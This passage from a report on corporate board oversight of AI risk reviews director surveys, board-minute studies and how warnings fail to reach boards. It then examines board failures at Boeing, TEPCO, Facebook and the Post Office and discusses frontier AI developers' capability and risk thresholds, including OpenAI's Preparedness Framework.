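It is hard to say how fast boards' attention to AI has grown. In NACD's *AI and Board Governance* (2023), 28% of respondents said AI was a regular feature of board conversations. Comparing that with the 62% who set aside time for AI in 2025 may overstate the growth, because a board that discussed AI once could truthfully tick the 2025 box. NACD's *2025 Private Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) makes a similar comparison for private companies. Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* reports a late-2025 survey of 772 directors and executives worldwide, but "every meeting" is a stricter test than "regular".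 Growth since 2023 could therefore be anything from nothing to a doubling.

The 2025 figures are still the association's latest on this question. NACD (2026) gathered 192 responses for its next public-company survey, which covers strategy, risk and human capital but has no separate section on AI. NACD's *2026 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2026) reports a gap between how boards discuss risk in general and the information they need.

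### Policies without a stated appetite

Fewer directors report a board AI policy when asked specifically about formal ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* describes a September 2025 survey by Diligent, which sells software to boards. In that survey, 22% of public-company directors said their board had adopted formal policies on AI governance or oversight.

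None of the 13 options in NACD's survey mentions a risk appetite, tolerance or limit, so the survey can't show how many boards have set one. The nearest thing to direct evidence is McKinsey's *The board's role in managing emerging AI risks*, a panel discussion in which the moderator asked three directors how boards define an appetite for AI risk in practice. Manjula Talreja mentioned being on a board that always asks about keeping humans in the loop. Deneen DeFiore wanted companies to write down what they will and won't do with AI, and to revisit those principles constantly, even weekly or daily. Guy Gecht recommended technology committees. Nobody mentioned a number, a warning level or what would happen if a limit were breached.

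Three panellists can't represent directors in general, and they may have had limits that they didn't want to discuss in public. AI changes quickly enough to make an annual review look slow. But DeFiore's suggestion is still a problem for anyone who wants the board to set the appetite, because a board that meets every month or two can't revise anything weekly. Managers would have to make the weekly changes, and JPMorgan's managers showed how easily people raise limits that apply to themselves. A workable division would let managers tighten a limit at any time but require the board's approval to loosen it.

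When directors think about AI risk, they think mostly about losses to their own company. PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* asked roughly 600 directors of US public companies which AI risks most concerned them as overseers, allowing up to three answers. The top three were cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property (69%); heavy investment without clear returns (44%); and overreliance on AI outputs (35%). These are sensible concerns for a retailer, but we can infer little from them about how directors would handle a risk of mass casualties, which few of the companies surveyed have any reason to consider.

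### AI expertise in surveys and filings

In the same PwC survey, 71% of directors said their board needed to strengthen its AI skills, again choosing up to three answers. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Our annual Boardroom Bellwether report* (2026) drew on more than 300 governance professionals, who work alongside boards at companies, charities and public bodies. Only 6.5% of them rated their board's AI capability as strong.

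Boards don't seem to prioritise AI expertise when they recruit directors. PwC found that 81% of directors rate fit with the board's culture as very important in a new colleague, while 27% say the same of specialised expertise such as AI or cybersecurity. A director who slows down a profitable project by asking how staff tested the model might well be considered a poor fit.

Company filings provide a check that doesn't depend on directors' opinions. According to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), 17% of S&P 500 boards have a technology committee, up from 15% in 2021, so few boards have added one during the AI boom. Assigning AI to an existing committee is far more common. The accounting firm EY found in 2025 that 40% of the Fortune 100 companies it reviewed had given at least one committee responsibility for AI, up from 11% a year earlier.

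Counts of expert directors vary widely. EY found that 44% of the Fortune 100 companies it reviewed mentioned AI when describing a director's qualifications, up from 26% in 2024. But a report that Currier quotes secondhand found that only 13% of S&P 500 companies had a director with AI-related expertise. Fortune 100 companies are larger, which explains some of the gap, but the definition of expertise probably explains more. A director whose biography mentions AI may have trained models or only approved the purchase of a chatbot. Boards also replace few directors each year, so much of EY's 18-point rise probably came from companies rewriting the biographies of directors they already had.

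The most basic limitation of surveys and filings is that directors can't report what managers have kept from them. Directors may sincerely rate their information as good because they don't know what is missing. Usually one person answers for a whole board, and that person is a member or customer of an organization interested in governance, so the least attentive boards are probably missing. A ticked box records that an activity took place, but not how long it lasted.

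Surveying executives helps a little because they know what the board doesn't see, but some will rate a board poorly for interfering. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41% of the senior executives surveyed rated their board as excellent or good. A better survey would ask every director on a board to write down the company's AI limits from memory, then compare the answers with each other and with the written statement.

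### What the minutes record

For *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach read the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake, and classified what happened on each issue. They therefore did not have to rely on directors' memories.

| What happened | Frequency |
|---|---|
| The issue was supervisory, rather than a business decision for the board to make | 67% of issues |
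| Directors saw only one option | 99% of issues |
| Directors asked for more information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Directors took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of issues |
| Directors disagreed with the chief executive | 2.5% of issues |
| Directors did at least one of the last three things | 63% of meetings |

These boards were less passive than the 2.5% suggests. A meeting covers several issues, so directors who step in on a small share of them will still do so at most meetings. Disagreement may also be rare because chief executives don't propose what they know the board will reject, in which case the board has influence that the minutes don't record. But a board that approves whatever it receives could produce the same 2.5%, and telling the two apart requires knowing which proposals managers dropped.

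The single option is more worrying if boards are meant to set risk limits. Suppose the hospital group's managers recommend the middle cut-off for the scan reader and leave the other two out of the board paper. Directors can then ask whether the numbers are right, but they can't decide how many false alarms to accept to catch one more case, because managers have already decided that. Managers at a frontier developer would also be making the board's decision if they recommended release with some added safeguards and left out the option of waiting two months for more tests. A board could fix much of this with a standing rule that every proposal about an AI limit must include at least one stricter alternative and its drawbacks. The chief risk officer should write that alternative, because managers could propose an absurd one.

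The study covers only eleven partly state-owned companies and predates modern AI. Minutes are also an imperfect record, because the company writes them, directors approve them, and a careful secretary may leave out an argument. For a 2009 study, Beasley, Carcello, Hermanson and Neal interviewed 42 audit committee members at US companies. The interviews suggest that monitoring was serious at some companies and largely ceremonial at others.

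### How warnings get lost on the way up

Board minutes can only record information that reaches the board, and some never does. In a 2003 study, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. The most common reason was fear of being seen negatively. The study covered concerns of every kind, not just risks, and the 85% includes anyone who had felt this way even once, so it doesn't show what share of warnings goes unreported.

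Small losses at each level of management add up. Suppose an engineer's warning must pass through a team leader, a department head, a senior executive and the chief executive, and each passes on 80% of the warnings they receive (an invented figure). Only about 41% (0.8⁴) would reach the board, even though each of the four could honestly say they pass on nearly everything that matters.

Information about AI usually reaches the board through people who want the technology to succeed. *Governance of AI* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that boards' contact with management about AI is strongest with the chief executive and technology executives. These are also the people most likely to have promised savings from it. Directors seem to notice the problem. *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge* (Hodge, 2026) reports on a more recent PwC survey,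 which found that boards don't think highly of the information behind their companies' AI strategies.

Directors see even less between meetings. In Corporate Board Member and Diligent Institute's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), a survey of over 200 US public-company directors, 53% said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings. A one-page quarterly report is enough for a hospital board that has already decided when staff must switch off an AI tool, but it would be far too slow for a frontier developer that might finish testing a model and release it before the next meeting.

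Directors have little time to review even the information they receive. McKinsey's 2017 survey of directors found that boards spent 9% of their time on risk. Spencer Stuart reported that directors work an average of 242 hours a year. If the 9% share still holds, about 22 of those hours go to all the company's risks combined. If AI gets a tenth of that, a director spends a little over two hours a year on it, which is enough to review a one-page report each quarter but not to find out whether the report is misleading.

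### Experts, committees, advisers and direct access

The surveys don't show that an expert director reduces risk, and in the bank regressions, boards with financial experts often took more risk. A lone expert also has to persuade nine colleagues who can't follow the argument, which is how the "two-speed boards" of the financial crisis came about. Sandlin and colleagues therefore advise boards not to rely on one knowledgeable director.

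A technology committee gives a few directors more time for AI, which a board with only about two hours a year for the subject badly needs. But the survey evidence for committees is weak. In a 2026 survey of 104 directors, Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* found that 79% of those on a dedicated risk committee saw generative AI causing at least moderate change at their company, against 54% of other directors. Its percentages imply that only 19 of the 104 sat on such a committee, and the article notes that companies with risk committees may simply differ from others in size or industry.

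Outside advisers are an obvious way for boards to get information that managers don't control, but boards use them much less than they use managers. For *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte asked corporate secretaries and other governance staff what their boards had done in the previous six months to improve their understanding of AI. At public companies, 77% reported briefings from management and 26% reported presentations by outside experts. Outside advisers also need access to the company's test results. Without it, a professor can teach the board how language models work but can't tell it whether the company's own model passed its tests. An adviser whom the chief executive picks and pays also has a reason not to contradict management.

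Direct access to risk staff looks the most promising because it shortens the chain. If the engineer's warnings skip two of the four people, 64% of them reach the board instead of 41%. But risk staff can't report much if the company has never listed its AI systems. For most companies that use AI, an audit of where they use it would be a cheaper first step than recruiting an expert director, and it would make any director recruited later more useful.

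### Directors' own use of AI

Some people hope that directors can now close the information gap themselves. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, argues that AI gives directors analytical abilities that only management used to have. They could then spend less of each meeting receiving information and more of it challenging what they hear. Jørgensen also expects courts, regulators and investors to raise their standards, so that directors may find it hard to excuse missing a risk that an available tool would have found. (Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards.)

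Nobody knows how many directors use AI for board work. PwC reports that 40% use it in their oversight role, up from 35% a year earlier. Corporate Board Member found that 82% had used generative AI for board work in the past six months, and OnBoard (2026), which sells board software, puts the figure at 92%. The surveys' wording explains part of the difference, since a director who once asked a chatbot to explain a term has used AI for board work but may not think of it as part of overseeing the company. In Deloitte's survey, 71% of company secretaries at public companies were unsure whether their directors had used AI for meetings.

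Directors' answers about risky use are harder to believe. Corporate Board Member found that 49% had heard of board members using publicly available AI tools for board work, yet 96% knew of no one who had put board materials into an unapproved tool. Both can be true if directors use public tools only for general research, but about 30% had used generative AI to summarise board papers, and more than half said their company had no guidance for directors on using it.

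Boards already use AI in varied ways. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that executives and directors at Lloyds Banking Group use an AI agent to plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings, and that a director at another company asks an AI to argue against every proposed acquisition. The second use directly addresses the problem in the Israeli minutes, because it gives the board a case for rejecting the single option it is offered. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund went further and gave an AI system a vote on its board, which the country's financial regulator says is illegal.

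Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, objects that directors can't test the tool's output, and that a board could drift into groupthink if everyone relies on the same tool. Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey expect directors to verify AI outputs or have a person review them. A director can test part of the output, for example by looking up the page behind each claim in a summary, but this won't reveal a warning that the summary leaves out.

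The other difficulty is that a tool can only analyse the data it has. In the earlier example, 41% of warnings reach the board papers. If directors notice 60% of the warnings in a thick set of papers, they learn of about 25% of all warnings. A tool that helps them notice 90% raises this to 37%, about the same gain as removing two people from the chain. Even a perfect tool couldn't raise it above 41%. If an appendix shows the hospital's miss rate rising, AI will probably find it, but it can't find missed cases that the department never counted.

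Better analysis could lead managers to tell directors less. Directors with a good AI analyst monitor more strictly, and in the friendly-boards model a chief executive shares less with stricter monitors. Giving the AI analyst direct access to incident logs and raw test results would avoid some of this, provided that managers don't decide which logs it can read.

A frontier developer's directors would also have to choose which model to use, because the best one available might be their own company's. If they use it to read the safety reports on that model, or on a successor trained in a similar way, it may share the blind spots of the system they are checking. A rival's model would be more independent, but using it would give a competitor the company's most sensitive test results. The board could instead take a model whose weights another developer has published and run it on computers that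 the safety team controls, though the analysis would be somewhat weaker.

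## Case reports: boards in earlier technology disasters

Courts and public inquiries can obtain internal documents and question the people who wrote them, so their records cover decisions that endanger the public, which surveys and board minutes seldom do. The records of four disasters, at Boeing, Tokyo Electric Power, Facebook and the UK Post Office, do not show that any board had set its own limit on the kind of harm that followed. In at least three of the companies, someone had evidence of the danger well before the worst of the harm, and the company carried on much as before while it looked for more evidence.

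### Boeing: safety reports that stopped below the board

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design, which made the nose tend to tilt up. It had added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor of a type that weather or a bird could disable, and it forced the plane down in both crashes.

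Shareholders sued Boeing's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many disputes about how US companies are run. The judge let the claim against the board proceed (Zurn, 2021, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*). There was no trial, so the facts come from the shareholders' complaint, which a judge must read favourably before trial. But the shareholders had obtained over 630,000 pages of company records, and the judge found that the exhibits Boeing's lawyers offered in reply supported the complaint.

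According to the account that the Delaware Court of Chancery accepted, none of the Boeing board's five committees was responsible for airplane safety. The company did have a form of enterprise risk management, in which it gathered the main risks from all its business units every year and reported them to the audit committee, which passed them to the board. These reports dealt mostly with production and finance. Employees' safety complaints went to a separate group of middle managers, who had no channel to the directors. Three people present when the board approved the 737 MAX in August 2011 recalled no director asking how larger engines would affect safety. Power's critique of risk paperwork predicts this kind of failure.

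Boeing's engineers had assessed the software and concluded that a malfunction could be catastrophic if pilots took more than ten seconds to respond. But they assumed that pilots would respond within four, which made a dangerous outcome look almost impossible. As with Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, one convenient assumption determined the result. The board never saw the analysis and had no limit to compare it with.

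The Boeing board's conduct between the two crashes is harder to excuse, because by then the directors knew that a new plane had crashed and everyone on board had died. They held their first call about the crash 25 days later, and attendance was optional. For that call, executives prepared talking points that cast doubt on news reports blaming the software. In December the chief compliance officer's update to the audit committee did not list product safety among the year's compliance risks. In February 2019, before the second crash on March 10, the directors decided to postpone their own investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

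In December 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that without a fix, the Boeing 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A congressional committee disclosed the estimate a year later. That many crashes would have exceeded almost any limit on fatal accidents, but the FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software. A board with the same estimate might have done the same.

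The directors settled in November 2021. Boeing received $237.5 million and agreed to create a board committee for aerospace safety, appoint at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the roles of chair and chief executive.

### Tokyo Electric Power: a disputed number and a request for more study

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The water disabled the power supply for cooling, and three reactors melted down. The main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's official safety case assumed a tsunami of about 6 metres.

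The company, known as TEPCO, had a much higher figure. In 2002 a government research body concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off Japan's north-eastern Pacific coast, including off Fukushima, where none had been recorded. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole stretch and about 6% for any particular part. In 2008 a TEPCO unit used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts.

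Engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, that summer. A sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the earthquake assumption before TEPCO settled on defences. In February 2009 a manager told a meeting attended by the chair and the president that some people expected a tsunami of around 14 metres. TEPCO gave the 15.7-metre figure to the nuclear regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster, and had added no temporary protection in the meantime.

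TEPCO had measured the risk, or at least the height of the wave, and some of its most senior people had heard about it. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, describes the four former leaders whom a court later held liable as inside directors, executives who also sat on the board. These executives and the nuclear division handled the matter among themselves. No rule required them to bring it to non-executive directors, and the company had no limit on how much flood risk it would accept.

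Muto had some grounds for his decision. The research body had graded its confidence in this part of the assessment as C on a scale from A to D. The government's disaster-planning council had left the earthquake out of its plans, and the 15.7 metres was the worst result from many variations of the calculation. Commissioning experts to check a surprising number is also normal engineering practice.

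However, doubt about an estimate lowers the probability of disaster but doesn't eliminate it. A 6% chance of such an earthquake over 30 years is about one in 500 a year. Suppose the managers thought there was only one chance in four that the assessment was right and that the earthquake would cause a meltdown. The annual risk of a meltdown would then be one in 2,000. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency had long recommended that existing reactors have less than one chance in 10,000 a year of severe core damage, so even the discounted risk would have been five times the target. To get below the target, the managers would have needed to be more than 95% sure that the assessment was wrong or that the plant would survive.

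Of all the cases, this one gives the best argument for a numerical limit. Nobody needed to resolve the scientific dispute to see that the plant's risk probably exceeded a limit of one in 10,000. Without such a limit, the managers asked whether the assessment was correct, which would take years to answer, instead of asking whether they were confident enough that it was wrong.

#### What the courts disagreed about

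Shareholders asked TEPCO's audit and supervisory board to sue the executives. It did not, so they sued in March 2012. Their suit covered five former officials, and they initially sought 22 trillion yen, Fortune (2022) reports. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.321 trillion yen. About 1.6 trillion of that was for dismantling the plant and 4.6 trillion for decontamination and related measures, with most of the rest for compensating victims, according to *News Watch*, published by CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power.

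The District Court considered the 2002 assessment scientifically reliable enough to oblige managers to act. It also found that watertight doors and seals on the buildings that held vital equipment were a practical alternative to a sea wall. They would have taken about two years to install and would probably have prevented the worst of the accident.

The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025. It agreed that TEPCO should have respected the assessment but held that the tsunami was not foreseeable enough to make the executives liable. According to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), the court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate measures. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

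The two courts had much the same facts but disagreed about how strong a warning must be before someone has a duty to act on it. The answer should depend on what acting would cost. With a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, and invented costs of 10 billion yen for waterproofing and 1 trillion for a long shutdown, waterproofing pays for itself if the chance of disaster over the period in question is above about 0.08%, and the shutdown only if it is above 7.5%. The 2002 assessment can therefore reasonably seem too weak to a judge thinking mainly about a shutdown and more than strong enough to one thinking about waterproofing. In the executives' criminal trial, which ended in acquittals in 2019, the argument was largely about a shutdown.

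Acting on the 2008 estimate might also have failed to prevent the disaster. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to residents, reasoning that a sea wall designed around that estimate would probably have failed because the real earthquake was far larger and the water came from a different direction. This reasoning applies much less to watertight doors, which don't depend on the wave's direction.

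Another company, Japan Atomic Power, did act before the disaster. It raised the wall around the cooling pumps at its Tokai No. 2 plant, further down the coast, to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres at the plant, above the old wall and below the new one. Water got in through an unfinished section and knocked out one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool. The company's managers had an easier decision, since the prefecture had published a higher tsunami estimate and the work was small. But their example makes it hard to argue that nobody in the industry could have justified spending money on such a forecast.

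A frontier developer's evidence about mass-casualty risk looks more like TEPCO's evidence about tsunamis than like a bank's evidence about its risks, and responding with further research can always be defended. The Fukushima plant ran unprotected while its tsunami risk was being studied, and the tsunami struck before the study was finished. A board can't settle the science, but it can decide in advance which temporary safeguards will apply from the day a serious warning arrives until the research is complete. For a model that might help with weapons, these could include limiting access to known customers.

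### Facebook: a limit that the founder's board could not enforce alone

Facebook had a limit on sharing users' data, but a regulator had written it. In a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the company promised to get users' permission before sharing their data beyond what their privacy settings allowed. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of people through a quiz app that also collected information about its users' friends. Facebook learned of this in 2015 and accepted assurances that the consultancy would delete the data. The public learned the scale of the data collection in March 2018.

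The FTC concluded that Facebook (whose parent company is now called Meta) had broken the agreement and fined it $5 billion in 2019, as Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) recounts. The agreement had also required regular outside assessments of the company's privacy controls. The accounting firm PwC assessed the two years to February 2017 and found the controls effective, although Facebook had discovered the problem during that period. The Financial Stability Board recommends independent assessors as one safeguard, but this one missed the most important breach of the period it reviewed.

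Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, chaired the board and controlled a majority of shareholders' votes, so directors who wanted to restrict the company's use of data would have had to restrict the person who could replace them. Shareholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations and of agreeing to the $5 billion penalty partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion, and the case settled in July 2025 after one day of testimony in a rare trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). Directors thought Zuckerberg was essential to the business and saw no sign that he was personally involved in the lapses, according to testimony reported in Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials*.

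The court approved the $190 million settlement in April 2026. Insurers are paying it, so the directors pay nothing, and the sum is under 3% of what the shareholders had sought. The deal also requires stronger privacy oversight and protection for whistleblowers, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. Because the case settled, no court decided what the directors knew or whether they had shielded the founder. Facebook is therefore the weakest of the four cases as evidence about a board's conduct, though its voting structure is a matter of record.

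The FTC's 2019 order made Facebook set up a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove alone, so the agency evidently thought the company's governance structure mattered. If one person controls a company's votes, a risk limit binds that person only when someone with independent power, such as a regulator, can enforce it.

### The Post Office: directors, lawyers and a faulty accounting system

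The Post Office is a company owned by the British government. Many of its branches are run by self-employed subpostmasters, who had to make up any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999 the accounts ran on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system that sometimes showed shortfalls that didn't exist. Around 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly convicted up to 2015, and there is a "real possibility" that 13 people killed themselves as a result, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

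An accounting error looks the same as a theft, because either way the branch has less money than its computer records show. The Post Office, which brought many of the prosecutions itself, tended to treat shortfalls as theft or carelessness. Some innocent people pleaded guilty to lesser charges to avoid prison, and their convictions made Horizon look reliable. An independent check of disputed branch accounts, like the hospital's second readings of scans, would have given directors an actual error rate to set a limit on.

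The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry heard evidence about several moments when directors could have learned more. In July 2013 Second Sight, outside investigators hired by the Post Office, reported that two software defects had affected 76 branches, though they had found no system-wide problem. A week later a barrister advised the Post Office that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell courts about known bugs, which put past convictions in doubt. When the board met the next day, the general counsel, Susan Crichton, waited outside while the chief executive, Paula Vennells, presented the paper on Horizon. The minutes record directors' concern that Second Sight's review had exposed the business to claims of wrongful prosecution. Alice Perkins, who chaired the board, later testified that she had not seen the barrister's advice at the time.

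In 2016 another chair, Tim Parker, received a review by a senior barrister that raised further questions about Horizon and past prosecutions. Parker did not share it with the rest of the board because of legal advice about keeping it confidential. Unlike Boeing's board, this one had commissioned outside scrutiny, but the most damaging findings went to lawyers or to a single director, and legal confidentiality gave people a respectable reason not to pass them on to the full board.

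The inquiry has yet to publish its findings on most of this evidence. Its first volume, published in July 2025, deals with the human impact and compensation, but it did conclude that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) said in July that the five volumes analysing events and decisions were still "some months away", and that people facing criticism were receiving warnings and a chance to respond. Those volumes could change the account of what individual directors knew.

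### Boeing again: a board that heard about the risks

The best-documented case of a company slowing down for safety is Boeing after its 2021 settlement. Its directors began discussing airplane safety at every meeting, and the new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. In April 2022, managers planned to reach a production rate of 38 737 MAX airplanes a month by the end of the year. In December, they presented staffing, quality and suppliers as risks to that plan and moved the target to mid-2023. Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026) credits the board with agreeing to slow production for quality and safety.

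That credit needs some qualification. In the details recited in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), managers set the new dates and reported them to the board. Those details don't include directors overruling managers who wanted to go faster. Still, the company repeatedly accepted fewer deliveries because of defects, and its directors were told why and supported it.

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Workers had removed four bolts from the panel to repair some rivets, and nobody put the bolts back, recorded the removal or inspected the work. The FAA then blocked Boeing's planned increases in MAX production and capped it at 38 planes a month, a firmer limit than the company had set for itself.

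Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026 because a poor result doesn't prove that directors acted in bad faith. The complaint spent 95 pages listing reports to the board that the shareholders considered warnings. The defendants' lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Zurn called the reports yellow flags at most, and noted that many concerned hazards unrelated to the door plug.

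But acting in good faith is a lower standard than running an effective risk appetite. The reports showed that debris left inside aircraft exceeded Boeing's own control line, and that wrongful sign-offs of work as complete by employees had stayed "steady" from 2021 to 2023 despite training and new tools. Like many of the Australian financial firms, Boeing had a measured tolerance, in this case for debris, and regular reports of a breach. It responded with improvement plans, but a figure staying too high for too long did not force any production line to stop.

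### Comparing the cases

| Case | Limit on this harm | Measurement | What directors heard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing, 2011–2019 | None from the board | Engineers' analysis with an optimistic assumption | Little about safety until after the first crash | Planes flew on, and directors postponed an inquiry |
| TEPCO, 2008–2011 | None for flooding risk | A disputed estimate of 15.7 metres | Some executive directors knew | More study, with no temporary protection |
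| Facebook, 2012–2019 | A regulator's agreement on consent | Outside assessments that missed the breach | Never decided in court | Accepted a promise to delete the data |
| Post Office, 1999–2019 | None on unsafe prosecutions | No reliable count of false shortfalls | Some defects, but not the key legal advice | Defended Horizon for years |
| Boeing, 2022–2024 | Control lines for some defects | Frequent and detailed | A great deal | Slower production and improvement plans |

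Readers who know how the cases in the table ended may overestimate how obvious the need to act was beforehand. In 1995 the psychologist Kim Kamin and the legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski tested this effect by asking people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who judged the question in advance thought it should. Others received the same facts but also learned that a flood had happened, and 57% of them judged the city negligent for not taking the precaution.

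Judging TEPCO's executives by the outcome at Fukushima would be the same mistake. The water at the plant reached roughly the height that TEPCO's unit had calculated in 2008, but the match was partly luck, because the calculation assumed a much smaller earthquake in a different place. The fair way to judge the executives is by the probability they could have defended in 2008, so the comparison with a target of one in 10,000 is more damaging to them than the height of the wave.

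Case reports are also biased towards failures, as the bank inquiries were, and here that makes uncertain warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose companies receive 1,000 warnings as serious and as uncertain as TEPCO's, ignore them all, and one in a hundred proves right. Inquiries into the ten disasters will find an ignored warning behind each, but nobody will investigate the other 990. Acting on all 1,000 would still be right if each precaution cost less than a hundredth of what a disaster costs. Case reports can't show this because nobody counts the precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Nor do they count accidents that were avoided. The delays at Boeing in 2022 may have prevented one, but it would not appear in any court record.

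Lawsuits add another bias, because the shareholder cases concerned the losses directors had caused the company. The money from the TEPCO judgment would have gone to the utility, and the money from the Boeing and Facebook settlements went to the companies. Harm to passengers, evacuees and users mattered in these cases mainly because it led to the company's losses, so the courts had little reason to ask whether a board had set a fair limit on the danger to those people.

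These doubts don't undermine one pattern, because it concerns what people did before they knew the outcome. At Boeing in 2018, TEPCO in 2008 and the Post Office in 2013, a credible warning led to further inquiry or legal caution while the dangerous activity continued. Continuing didn't require anyone to decide that the risk was acceptable. A board could reverse this by requiring the activity to stop or shrink after a specified warning unless the directors vote to continue. They might still vote wrongly, but they would have to ask for the evidence first, and the decision would be recorded in their names.

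Facebook fits this pattern poorly. It already had a written limit, and the difficulty was making a controlling founder obey it. A vote to continue is a weak safeguard when the chief executive can replace the directors who cast it. Boeing's door plug failure doesn't fit either. The directors were constantly asking about safety, but only an inspection on the factory floor, not a report, could have caught four missing bolts on one plane.

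## Company documents: the AI risk limits that developers have written

The boards of Boeing, TEPCO and the Post Office had set no limit of their own on the harm their companies later caused. Frontier developers have at least written safety frameworks, which describe abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release, or even to keep training, without stronger safeguards. Most of the frameworks don't state how much risk the company will accept once those safeguards are in place, and they usually leave that judgement to managers.

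Many of the frameworks follow from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. There, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. The companies could define those thresholds by estimates of risk, safeguards, a model's abilities or other factors, and they mostly chose abilities.

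### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model can do. For example, a developer might decide that its model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $10 billion in damage by more than one percentage point.

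Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies had set capability thresholds but no clear risk thresholds. A company that releases a model still accepts some risk, perhaps a 0.01% rise in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon, even if no one there has calculated it.

Koessler and colleagues propose that a company set a risk threshold, use it to identify which abilities are too dangerous, and then base its decisions mainly on tests of those abilities. Stating the acceptable risk in advance makes it harder for staff to rationalize a convenient figure once a model is ready for release. But estimates of AI risk are highly unreliable, and a hard limit on the estimate would give staff an incentive to produce low ones, much as JPMorgan's limit encouraged the use of a model that halved its value at risk. Koessler and colleagues would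 therefore use risk estimates to inform decisions but not to determine them.

They regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds. Setting a threshold means weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much safety is worth paying for and choosing how to treat uncertainty, on behalf of people who have no say in the company. In the meantime, they encourage companies to experiment with their own thresholds.

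A company that sets a capability threshold without a risk threshold leaves out the reason for its choice. The hospital board set its ceiling on missed cases after weighing missed disease against false alarms, so a critic can challenge that judgment. A developer that writes only "meaningful help to novices" hasn't recorded how much danger it thinks such help creates, so a critic has no way to show that the threshold is wrong.

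### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability, with two thresholds in each. The table shortens the wording.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in making a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat from start to finish without human help |
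| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Outdoes human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

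A model at the High level needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases it. At the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

Parts of OpenAI's risk limits are precise. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It compares a model's help with weapons to what the tools of 2021 could provide, so this threshold doesn't rise as rival models improve. Other parts are open to interpretation because OpenAI doesn't define how many systems are "many" or how much help is "meaningful". The largest gap is that OpenAI doesn't say how low the probability of severe harm must be for the risk to count as sufficiently minimised. If the safeguards left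 a 1% yearly chance of thousands of deaths, readers could disagree about whether that breached the limit.

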